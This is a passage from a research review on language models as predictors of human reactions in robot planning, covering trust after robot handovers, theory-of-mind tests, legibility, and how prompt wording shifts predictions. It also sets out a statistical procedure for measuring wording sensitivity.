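| Expected score, good handover | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Expected score, deliberate failure | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Robot's choice | Fail on purpose | Hand over properly |

A difference of 10 percentage points in one prediction can make the robot do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. The same difference would move a survey estimate by 10 points, but in a planner it may have no effect or change everything the robot does next.

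However, a reversal close to the threshold does little harm. If wording A's predictions are correct, a planner that follows wording B loses only half a point on average. In general, the number of points lost by choosing the wrong action is 10 times the distance between the true value of a − b and 0.2, so a planner loses a lot only when its prediction is far off.

Of the 15 participants who saw the robot pass the scissors properly, 14 then accepted the knife, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw it fail. The observed drop of 83 percentage points is more than four times the threshold. The groups are small, but the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts, about 53 to 92 points, is entirely above the threshold. At the observed rates, the expected score is −8.3 after a good handover and −2.0 after a deliberate failure.

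A human model's predictions could move more than 60 percentage points from the observed rates before the planner chose the worse action, and most of the paraphrase effects in survey simulations are smaller than that. But the planner would also choose the worse action if the model predicted the same trust after a success as after a failure. Then a − b would be zero, the robot would never fail on purpose, and the average loss would be 6.3 points. This is an inference from the trust ratings, because Zhang and Soh didn't use FLAN-T5 in the utensil study. They also didn't repeat the study with a reworded prompt, so it is unknown whether the larger model's plan would have changed.

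The threshold also depends on how serious the accident is, because it equals the points lost by failing on purpose divided by the points lost in the accident. If a dropped knife meant losing 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 2 percentage points, and a small change in the prediction could affect whether the robot took the precaution.

Overconfidence can also push a planner over the threshold. Suppose the true chances of accepting the knife are 55 percent after a good handover and 45 percent after a failure, but the model predicts 95 and 5 percent. The model correctly predicts that a failure makes acceptance less likely, but it exaggerates the effect, so the robot fails on purpose when it shouldn't and loses 1 point on average. Zhang and Soh found signs of overconfidence in text-davinci-003 on another task, judging whether a household robot's actions are socially appropriate.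 On their measure, a ratio of 1 means that a model's answers are as spread out as people's. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.65, which means it was too certain, while the smaller FLAN-T5 scored 1.28, which means it wasn't certain enough.

### Spatial errors and missing facts

Some of the failures in the study had little to do with wording. The task about appropriate behaviour used 800 simulated household scenes, each rated by 15 people. The prompt described each scene in text, including the distance between the robot and each person. With the ratings reduced to appropriate or inappropriate, text-davinci-003 agreed with the majority 96 percent of the time about carrying small objects and 94 percent about carrying drinks. Whether it is rude to vacuum depends largely on how close people are. The model agreed with the majority only 56 percent of the time about vacuuming and 52 percent about mopping,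 barely better than chance.

Zhang and Soh examined the vacuuming and mopping scenes that the model had misjudged. In 56 of them, the robot would clearly have entered somebody's personal space. They asked both language models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, and both were wrong all 56 times. When they asked the larger model to reason step by step, it got 15 right. In one wrong answer, the model correctly gave the distance to the nearest person as 0.53 metres and the reach of the working area as 2 metres, but still answered that the robot would not intrude.

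Zhang and Soh selected these scenes because the models had already failed on them, so 0 out of 56 is not a general error rate. But it does show a different fault from copied trust, because the model correctly repeated the necessary facts from the prompt and then drew the wrong conclusion. A test of wording sensitivity would miss this mistake if every paraphrase produced it. The fault is not entirely separate from the effect of wording, since asking for step-by-step reasoning also changes the prompt, and it helped a little.

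Models that take images as well as text have had similar trouble. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested several of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, with 4,968 questions about 60 scenes filmed by robots moving through crowds. The questions covered where people were, how they were moving and whether they were reacting to the robot. The researchers marked each pedestrian with a number and supplied a view from above, but even the best model agreed with human answers less often than a simple rule-based method did.

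The utensil study showed a third kind of error, a missing fact. Five people in the language-model group fetched the whisk themselves. The planner predicted that they would refuse the knife too, so the robot offered it next, and all five accepted. They explained that the knife's handle resembled the spatula's, which the robot had already managed, while the whisk's shorter handle looked harder to pass. Two others accepted the knife after seeing the robot fail on the scissors, because they thought scissors had a different shape from the other items. Object shape therefore explains seven of the nine times that this group let the robot pass the knife. The human model did not account for shape, and paraphrasing the prompt could not have added that information, though describing the handles would have.

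Zhang and Soh conclude that language models are suited to predicting behaviour at the level of tasks, such as whether a person will accept help, and that other software should handle geometry and movement. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, divided the work in a similar way. They simulated hunters on a grid and calculated the distances between hunters and prey in advance, so the language model only had to choose a strategy.

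### What later planners report about prompts

Research on language models in robots has grown quickly, but its methods vary so much that results are hard to compare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* and found the work largely exploratory, with varied experimental set-ups and measures. Few recent planners that predict human behaviour come with a test of whether paraphrasing the prompt would change the robot's actions.

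Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, built a planner for a construction game. A person and a robot arm assemble coloured pieces into one structure, but each has seen only a flat picture of the finished structure from their own side. The robot has to work out what the person's picture looks like. For each of four candidate pictures, GPT-5.4 nano predicts what a person with that picture would do, then compares the prediction with what the person has actually done. The result updates the robot's belief by Bayes' rule:

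new belief in goal g ∝ old belief in g × P(person's action | g)

Five graduate students played the game. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 when the robot did not estimate their goal, and all five finished in both cases. Four of the five gave up with a third robot, which had learned by trial and error in simulation. The probability the system assigned to the correct picture rose on average after each update, but a difference of about one step among five people is weak evidence that the predictions helped.

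Mangalindan and colleagues do not report testing the prompt's wording. Because the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, an effect of wording could grow with each update. Suppose there are only two possible goals, the person's actions favour neither, and the wording multiplies the odds of the wrong goal by 1.5 at each update. The robot's belief in the wrong goal would rise from 50 percent to 60 percent after one update and 69 percent after two, the number of updates in a typical game. Rule-based software checks whether each move is physically possible, but it can't detect that a move serves the wrong goal.

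Prompt wording can affect less of the robot's planning in *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.3 70B predicts which household tasks a person will want next, for example coffee and then washing-up after a request for salmon, and the planner adds the first predicted task to the current one. A separate model, estimated from simulated trials, gives the probability that the person will drop something. A paraphrased prompt could therefore make the robot prepare for the wrong task, but it could not change the estimated risk of a dropped glass. In simulation, the combined system completed 85 percent of tasks, compared with 57 percent for a planner without the human model and 20 percent for the language model alone. Dash and colleagues used two styles of prompt, one with examples of past tasks and one with step-by-step reasoning, and did not report their results separately.

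Other researchers added information about the person or the robot to the prompt, rather than only rewording it. Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act using Large Language Models for Interactive Agreement*, found that stating the robot's current action was critical for getting the robot to switch between waiting for a person and approaching them. In the hunting game, Justus and Baber added "You are risk averse" to a prompt, and the model's answer changed from stag to hare.

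The hunting game also shows why a planner needs probabilities. Two hunters earn 5 points each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, and a hare is worth 1 point. If distances don't matter, a robot should hunt the stag whenever its partner is more than 20 percent likely to do so. Justus and Baber asked for a one-word answer at temperature zero, which shows the model's more likely answer but not whether the other answer had a probability of 5 or 45 percent.

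Another problem is that Llama 3.1 70B agreed with two game-theory experts much more closely (kappa of 0.60) than the 30 human participants did (0.07). A robot that works with ordinary players needs to predict the choices they actually make. The researchers treat the model's score as a success, but it would be one only if the robot's partner were an expert.

Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) give the clearest comparison of phrasings in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*. They showed GPT-4o pictures from a robot's camera and asked how the robot should move among the people in view. They added sentences such as "Perform competitively against humans" to the instructions. These sentences contain no information about the scene, yet accuracy on 60 test pictures ranged from 50.0 to 63.3 percent across eleven set-ups. The gap is only eight pictures,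 so part of it may be luck. On another set of 160 pictures, accuracy ranged from 50.0 to 56.3 percent.

In that experiment, GPT-4o chose the robot's action itself, so there was no separate planner that might have offset a small change. Xiao and Yamasaki also had smaller, fine-tuned models, including Phi-2, describe what the pedestrians would do next. The similarity between Phi-2's descriptions and the human ones ranged from 0.34 to 0.63 (1 would indicate identical meaning), depending on the added sentence. Differences in training may account for some of that range.

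Current models respond to evidence about a partner, which FLAN-T5 often failed to do. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the partner's performance or the rules of the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol changed or kept their decision as the evidence required in every pair. Of these four, only GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in both halves of every pair. When choosing a contract, for example, Gemini and Claude bought more protection than the evidence justified, both after a partner's success and after a failure.

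The models in this test decided how far they themselves should rely on a partner, rather than predicting what a person would do. The two abilities can conflict, because a model that judges reliability well might expect people to be cautious about a robot passing a knife after seeing it pass only blunter objects. In the utensil study, 14 of 15 participants were not cautious.

### Language models as test users

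Some researchers use a simulated person to evaluate a robot rather than to plan its actions. *COOPERA* (2025), for example, describes a system for long-term assistance in which a language model invents a resident's traits and habits, then generates the tasks the resident carries out. The system runs the model at a high temperature to make the resident's days differ, so variation between runs is intentional.

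*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) shows how much the choice of test user can matter. It evaluated robots that move household objects without being asked, such as putting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. One test user followed a script, so if the robot had moved the bowl to the wrong place, the user fetched it from there at the usual time. The other was GPT-4o-mini, which decided whether to leave the bowl where it was, put it back or take it to where it would be needed.

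The table shows the share of the user's actions that each robot saved, minus the extra work of putting things back. A negative figure means the robot made more work than it saved.

| Method controlling the robot | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|
| GAP, Patel and Chernova's method | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini without a planner | 19.5% | −174.5% |
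| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% |

GAP came first with both the scripted user and the language-model user, but the order of the other methods changed. SLaTe-PRO was last with the scripted user and second with the language model. Patel and Chernova attribute the collapse of STREAK and the unplanned GPT-4o-mini to errors that build up as the user reacts to the robot. They had already limited STREAK to two actions per time step with the language-model user to keep it from running out of control.

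The prompt may also have contributed. Patel and Chernova instruct the simulated user to put an object back only if leaving it would do harm or if they have no further use for it, and to carry an object they will need soon straight to where they will need it. But in the first of five worked examples, the user puts back a plate that they will need at the sink in about ten minutes. This example contradicts the instruction and favours the one response that counts against the robot's score. Removing it, or moving it to the end of the list, might change the results.

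Patel and Chernova do not report trying other versions of the prompt. They cite Zhang and Soh to support using a language model in place of a person, and add that studies with real users should validate the approach. Until someone runs those studies, a score of −159.9 percent could mean that the robot was very unhelpful or that the simulated user put things back more often than a real one would.

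## Tests of whether models judge a robot as an observer would

Most of the robot planners described so far use a language model to predict what a person will do. A robot may also need to predict what a person watching it will think, because people react to what they see without knowing the robot's reasons. For example, the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before carrying an object somewhere else. Someone who doesn't know this may find the movement pointless. If the robot could use a language model to predict how a plan would look to that person, it could choose another plan or explain the plan first.

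Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe. Judging a robot as an observer would takes a second layer of this ability, because the model has to work out what the observer thinks the robot is doing. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) adds that the observer's idea of the robot may be wrong, in which case the robot has to judge its plan by that mistaken idea.

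### Four ways a plan can look

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether models recognise four types of behaviour that robotics researchers had already defined.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The plan matches what the observer expects, given a known goal | A rover crosses a grid by the shortest route, as the observer expected |
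| Legible | The movements so far show which goal the robot is pursuing | A robot could deliver a block to its left or its right, and takes a step left |
| Predictable | The goal is known, and the movements so far show how the robot will reach it | Two routes lead to the same place, and the robot takes a step along the left one |
| Obfuscatory | The movements so far fit several goals, which hides the real one | A robot ten steps from each of two places moves to a point seven steps from both |

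Legible and predictable behaviour can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two targets that are side by side. An observer who knows the target would expect a straight line, but a straight line fits both targets at first. A path that curves early is longer but reveals the target sooner. For a movement divided into time steps, the legibility score is

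legibility = Σ f(t) · P(g* | movement up to t) / Σ f(t), summed over time steps t

where g* is the true goal, P is the probability that the observer gives it, and f(t) is a weight that is larger for early steps. In an invented example with three steps, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. If the observer gives the true target probabilities of 50, 60 and 100 percent as the straight movement unfolds, its legibility is 0.62. If the probabilities for the curved path are 80, 90 and 100 percent, its legibility is 0.87.

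If a language model stood in for the observer, it would supply P, so a paraphrase that changed P could change the robot's path. Verma and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, which is enough to reject a plan but not to choose the more legible of two plans.

### Close to people on the plain prompts

Verma and colleagues wrote 20 situations, one for each of four behaviours in each of five settings. The settings included the Fetch robot, a search-and-rescue team and a shipping port. Each prompt described the robot, its goal and its plan, defined the behaviour, and asked whether the observer would find the plan, for example, explicable or legible. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered these prompts in late 2023. The researchers also recruited 100 people, 20 for each setting, who read the same descriptions.

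People gave the answer that the researchers considered correct about 70 percent of the time. The average was 80 percent for legible behaviour, 83 percent for predictable and 75 percent for obfuscatory, but only 44 percent for explicable, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers expected observers to find Fetch's tucking and crouching inexplicable, yet 14 of 20 people found the plan explicable. A robot that has to predict how people see its behaviour needs the answer those 14 gave, even though the study counted it as wrong.

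Verma and colleagues found that the distribution of GPT-4's answers was closer to people's than to the researchers' own. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.04 between GPT-4 and people and 0.30 between GPT-4 and the researchers. Because the statistic compares only overall distributions, it could be zero even if GPT-4 and people disagreed about which plans were legible. Similarly, a simulated survey can match the totals but get individuals' answers wrong.

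Participants also rated GPT-4's written explanations, and the averages for the four behaviours ranged from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5. The lowest rating for a single explanation was 2.4, for the Fetch plan. GPT-4 called that plan inexplicable, wrongly claiming that the block was already in the right place. Its answer matched the researchers' answer, but most people disagreed with it.

### An unreadable label, a blocked view and repeated questions

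Verma and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 would still do well after three changes. In one, they added that the robot wore a label saying "Not a Legible Agent", which the observer could not read. The correct answer stayed the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four behaviours.

In another test, the researchers added the sentence "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment" and a third answer option, "can't say", which was now the correct answer. GPT-4 answered correctly in one of the 20 situations.

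Verma and colleagues also asked the same question ten times. At temperature 2, GPT-4 switched between yes and no, while GPT-3.5 Turbo often gave irrelevant replies. The researchers concluded that the models' apparent theory of mind was an illusion.

For comparison, 20 new participants read the text of one Fetch situation and watched a video of the real robot picking up a block and stepping to one side. Eighteen said the movement was legible. When the robot wore a label in print too small to read, 17 of 20 said the movement was legible. When the researchers blurred the robot so that people couldn't see what it was doing, 15 of 20 correctly chose "can't say" and the other five chose "no".

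A version of GPT-4 that accepts images received four selections of frames from the same videos. When the label was unreadable, it answered correctly every time. With the blurred robot, it reported for three of the four selections that the robot wasn't clearly visible, but still described the movement as legible.

### What the three changes measure

Only the label comes close to testing sensitivity to wording, because it adds text but no information the observer could use. But the label is a distraction rather than a paraphrase. Verma and colleagues worded each situation in only one way, so their study cannot show whether a paraphrase would have changed GPT-4's answers.

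The sentence about the blocked view changes the situation, so a good model of human behaviour should change its answer, but GPT-4 usually didn't. This is the same kind of failure as rating "shame" and "shave" alike in the experiments on moral judgement.

The prompt may have made the failure more likely. It included an instruction to imagine being the observer and a statement that the observer could not see the robot, but it also included an exact description of what the robot did, so GPT-4 may have judged the plan as described. People in the follow-up saw the blurred video, which made the blocked view hard to overlook. They also faced only one situation, while GPT-4's score of one in 20 covers all the situations. Nobody gave people the other 19 altered prompts, so their score on the full test is unknown.

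Repeating the question measures run-to-run variation, and a temperature of 2 exaggerates it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent at temperature 1. Ten answers will then all agree about 35 percent of the time. At temperature 2, the probability of "yes" falls to 75 percent and ten answers will all agree only about 6 percent of the time, although the model's underlying prediction is the same. Variation can be desirable in a simulated sample. If 14 people find a plan explicable and six do not, a model that answers "yes" in all ten runs reproduces the majority view but not the disagreement.

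Verma and colleagues note that earlier researchers considered one wrong answer on a test like the label test enough to reject a claim of theory of mind. By that standard, the human participants would fail too, since three of the 20 gave the wrong answer with the label. The human figures are also imprecise. For 15 correct answers out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 51 to 91 percent. The gap between people and GPT-4 on the blocked view is still large, and is good evidence that the GPT-4 of 2023 often ignored a fact that should have determined its answer.

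### Strong correlations with people's ratings

GPT-4 looked more capable in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024), which used it to repeat three studies of what people think of robots. The original studies had 186, 126 and 239 participants.

In one study, people watched 16 videos, such as one of a robot knocking a box off a table. They rated options for what the robot should do next, including apologising, asking for help and carrying on without comment. GPT-4 rated the same options after reading a short description of each video. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's, ranging from 0.66 for carrying on to 0.94 for asking for help.

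In another, people rated how desirable, intentional and surprising an action was, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Wachowiak and colleagues also reworded the descriptions, in case GPT-4 had seen the originals and their ratings in training, and the correlation was 0.81. This is the closest either study comes to a paraphrase test, and GPT-4 did well, although a correlation can stay the same while individual ratings change.

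The remaining study covered actions that people judge differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them. The differences between GPT-4's ratings of human and robot actions correlated with the differences in people's ratings at 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise, because GPT-4 tended to give the same rating whoever acted. Subtracting one rating from another also magnifies the noise in both, so correlations of differences are usually lower. But as with the blocked view, GPT-4's judgments were close to people's on ordinary descriptions, and it responded too little to a single fact that matters to them.

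A model's ratings could also correlate highly with people's and still be much too high. GPT-4 rated two kinds of robot communication, saying what is happening and saying what the robot will do next, 1.8 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. Such a shift does not change a rank correlation, but a robot that spoke whenever GPT-4's rating reached 4 would speak in many situations where people would prefer silence.

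Two changes to the set-up lowered the correlations. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" reduced them by 0.12 to 0.24, perhaps because these judgements depend more on intuition than on logic. Replacing the written descriptions with video frames and dialogue reduced the correlation in the first study from 0.82 to 0.57. GPT-4 described only half of the videos correctly. Its errors included mistaking a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp and missing that the robot had forced two people to step aside. A robot would not have a researcher's accurate description of the scene, so 0.57 is a better guide to how GPT-4 would have performed on a robot.

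### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Verma and colleagues' 20 situations with newer models, but related tests suggest that the unreadable label would now cause less trouble. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several models on standard stories about false beliefs and on new stories based on the kind of alterations GPT-3 had failed on. Models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and Claude, handled altered stories and prompts better. The researchers attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer rather than to a new kind of social understanding.

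Predicting people's answers is different from finding the right answer, because people often get it wrong. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Alice is out. The researchers asked models to predict how people would divide 100 percent among four containers when guessing where Alice will look. People gave the blue container 59 to 71 percent, depending on the version of the story, while GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85 percent. In about half of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 mentioned published findings that 80 to 90 percent of people choose the original container, but those studies mostly used two containers. A robot that relied on GPT-5's predictions would overestimate how well people keep track of what others know.

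GPT-5 can also plan actions that lead others to a particular belief, which a robot needs to do to behave legibly or obfuscate. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested this without letting the models persuade anyone in words. GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of the tasks and did better than the human participants. Its success depended more on the task's context than theirs did, so it could fail in particular settings even if its average is good.

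Models have more trouble judging how a real conversation with a robot felt to the person. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a social robot, translated from Swedish into English. The models rated each conversation from the robot's point of view. Their ratings of how much the person had enjoyed it correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. These correlations are lower than those Wachowiak and colleagues found, but the task is harder because the models must judge one person's feelings rather than the average of many people's.

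The correlations for whether the conversation had felt strange were negative, from −0.44 to −0.67, when accurate ratings would have made them positive. Seven participants had found the conversation both enjoyable and strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. People who talked about the novelty of speaking to a robot sounded interested, and the models apparently rated that interest as comfort.

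These correlations did not differ significantly across five versions of the robot's persona or ten question orders, so the models were consistently wrong about strangeness.

The size of this failure is uncertain because the result depends on one question whose scale the researchers reversed. In a check with invented conversations, the models' strangeness scores fell steadily as the mood improved. Lockwood and colleagues count this as the same failure, but a sensible rater would also give lower strangeness scores as the mood improved, so a scoring mistake could explain part of the reversal. A small live test still points to a real problem. Four laboratory members talked to a Nao robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of them discussed souls and consciousness with it and rated the strangeness 5 out of 5, while the robot rated it 1.

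Recognising a robot's social mistakes is also difficult for models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, collected about 400 videos of people talking to a tabletop robot in homes and student dormitories. Three trained annotators marked where the robot had behaved well or badly. In one case, the robot continued a face-recognition exercise after the user had left the room. None of the 18 models tested did well on all eight tasks, and people did substantially better than the models.

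Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, ran two of these tasks on Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a model specialised for robots. In one, the model classified a stretch of conversation as showing a social error, a social skill or neither. It was right 29.6 percent of the time from the transcript alone and 31.1 percent with a picture added, both below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. This was partly because it tended to label unremarkable exchanges as socially skilled, much as GPT-4 gave generous ratings. In the other task, it named the social attribute involved, such as engagement or intention, and adding a picture lowered its score from 38.2 to 34.2 percent.

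A robot can make some of these judgements without a language model. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which factors influence which, to predict whether people will find a moving robot competent and how they will interpret its intentions. The network's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were 0.78 and 0.75. It can also search for a movement that people would consider more competent. Because the network takes no prompt, wording can't affect its predictions, but it covers only the judgements its designers built in.

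### Inferring a partner's hidden goal

In the construction game described earlier, from Mangalindan and colleagues' August 2026 study, the robot had the observer's task. It used its partner's moves and words to infer which picture the partner was trying to match.

The five participants also rated their trust in the robot. The average was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after playing with the full system, 81.1 after playing with a version that did not estimate the person's goal, and 57.1 after playing with the robot that had learned by trial and error. Average trust was only 3.8 points higher when the robot estimated the goal, and with five people that difference could easily be chance.

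That last robot shows that results with artificial partners may not hold with people. In simulation, two copies of the trial-and-error system finished every game, in five steps on average, while two language-model planners finished only 60 percent of their games and needed 12 steps on average. With people, the ranking was reversed, and those who gave up on the trial-and-error robot did so because its behaviour frustrated them. A partner trained alongside the robot could coordinate with its moves, but people could not make sense of them. Designers therefore still need to check with people when a simulated observer rates a robot's behaviour as legible.

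### Robots that follow one phrasing and fail on another

Paraphrasing a user's instruction can also change what a robot does. Every paraphrase should lead to the same result, so this problem differs from predicting people, where the model has to match a human reaction.

Rewording an instruction can greatly change how well vision-language-action models perform. These models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested two of them, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 trials when told to "switch on the stove", but in only one when told to "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6 percent of the time. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 percentage points, even though its training had included rephrased instructions.

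Watts and Cui looked for large effects, so these examples are not typical. Their results with instructions written by ordinary people are more representative. In that test, 37 people watched videos of completed tasks and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do them. π0 succeeded 23 percent of the time with their wording, compared with 36 percent with the standard instructions.

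Stable performance can be misleading here too. Convoluted rewordings cut π0.5's success from 97 to 47 percent on tasks from its final stage of training, but barely changed its success of about 50 percent on other tasks, where the model may have been making little use of the instruction. Watts and Cui cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which robots did as well with nonsense as with a paraphrase because they were repeating memorised movements. But in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced the success of all four models tested.

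A model may interpret an instruction correctly but still fail to act on it correctly. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traced failures in one model and found that the part that processes language still identified the right task when the instruction was paraphrased, but the part that produces movements mishandled this information.

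Watts and Cui's remedy changes the instruction and leaves the robot's model as it is. They scored thousands of phrasings and had Claude turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". A language model then uses the rules to rewrite each instruction once before the robot moves. On tasks not used to write the rules, this raised π0's success rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 16 to 27 percent. No fixed rule can capture some effects. For example, adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

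## Testing whether a simulated result depends on its wording

Researchers can test for wording sensitivity without human answers, because the test only compares one paraphrase's predictions with another's. The procedure described here varies only the wording, unlike a specification curve, and researchers use it to check whether a result is larger than the differences that wording and chance alone produce. A result that passes may still be wrong about people, and only human data can show whether it is.

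### Choosing a quantity and writing the paraphrases

The researcher first chooses which quantity to test, such as the share of simulated shoppers who would buy a product, or the difference in that share between two products. This choice matters because wording can affect one quantity much more than another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36 percent of the variation in how original a model's ideas were, but only 4 percent of the variation in how many it produced.

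A gap between two conditions can also be stable when individual answers are not. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds as either gains or losses. Switching between gains and losses changed many answers, but the average effect was 0.363 for both fixed prompt templates and conversational rewordings.

The paraphrases should change only the form of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires every version to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and level of reasoning. A single version that breaks this rule can account for most of the measured effect of wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent, and wording accounted for 2.7 percent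 of the variance in the estimated score. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 percent.

### Having people check the paraphrases

Helm and Priebe used a language model to write and validate their paraphrases. The lists for sneakers and boots differ in more than the product. Every boot remark uses the word "boots", while the sneaker remarks switch between "sneakers", "trainers" and "athletic casual shoes". Some boot remarks also express a firmer intention, such as "I'm set on purchasing boots". If a simulated shopper responds to the customer's enthusiasm, part of the gap between boots and sneakers comes from this difference in wording. The comparison of sneakers with sneakers avoids this problem because both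 sets of remarks come from the same list.

Automatic checks can miss many bad paraphrases. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues used a language model to screen reworded robot instructions. One of the researchers, who knew the study's hypotheses, then read 240 that had passed and judged that 78 changed the task. When the researchers kept only the rewordings judged equivalent to the originals, the losses in robot performance stayed within their original margins of error.

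Other checks found far fewer errors. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 pairs of instructions and found that 97.3 percent kept the original task. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators checked 1,072 pairs of reworded questions and agreed with the automatic filter on 96.9 to 98.0 percent, depending on the benchmark. The error rate evidently varies with how the text is paraphrased and how strict the judge is, so a low rate in one study does not justify skipping the check in another.

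Annotators need a rule for what counts as a change of meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) instructs them to accept differences in style and word order, but to reject a flipped negation, a changed number or name, a reversed comparison, or any addition or omission that alters the claim. Chidichimo and colleagues used a fixed list of exclusions instead of human ratings and kept 89 of 108 pairs of survey questions. Their list excluded changes of scope or strength, such as replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary".

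The researchers fixed the list before seeing any model's results. The annotators also judged the 328 instruction pairs before the models ran, and did not know which verdict would favour the benchmark. Without such precautions, researchers could reject a paraphrase because they dislike its result.

Researchers simulating people also need to check whether a change in wording could affect how a person would respond. For example, a friend might react differently to "I'm considering buying boots" than to "I'm set on purchasing boots," even though both name the same product.

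### Separating wording from chance

The researcher then runs every paraphrase several times. With only one run each, differences between wordings include run-to-run variation, so the share of variance attributed to wording is an upper bound. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes this about its own simpler calculation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that repeated runs of the same description disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while gain and loss descriptions disagreed in 34.3 percent. Run-to-run variation therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between gain and loss descriptions.

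In the invented example below, a researcher simulates a whole survey three times with each of four wordings and records the percentage of people who say yes.

| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 52 | 54 | 52 |
| B | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| C | 47 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| D | 57 | 59 | 61 | 59 |

The variance between runs of the same wording is 4. The variance of the four averages is 28.7, but some of that is chance, because each average comes from only three runs. The variance due to wording is therefore

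variance of the averages − (variance between runs / runs per wording) = 28.7 − 4/3 = 27.3

The standard deviations are 5.2 percentage points between wordings and 2 points between runs. If the researcher reports the average of M wordings with R runs each, its standard error is

√(27.3/M + 4/(MR))

This is 2.7 points for the twelve runs in the table. Running the same four wordings 30 times each would reduce it only to 2.6 points, but running twelve wordings once each would reduce it to 1.6 points with the same total number of runs. These figures are rough because four wordings are too few to estimate precisely how much results vary between wordings.

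When N personas answer each wording, the variance of the average answer has four parts:

σ²_persona/N + σ²_wording/M + σ²_reaction/(NM) + σ²_run/(NMR)

The wording term covers shifts that affect all personas alike, and the reaction term covers differences in how individual personas respond to a wording. Messing gives a longer formula that also covers the choice of model and temperature. Adding personas shrinks every term except the wording term, so a confidence interval that omits it becomes too narrow as the sample grows. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 percent confidence intervals based on one wording and one judging model contained the target value only 78 percent of the time.

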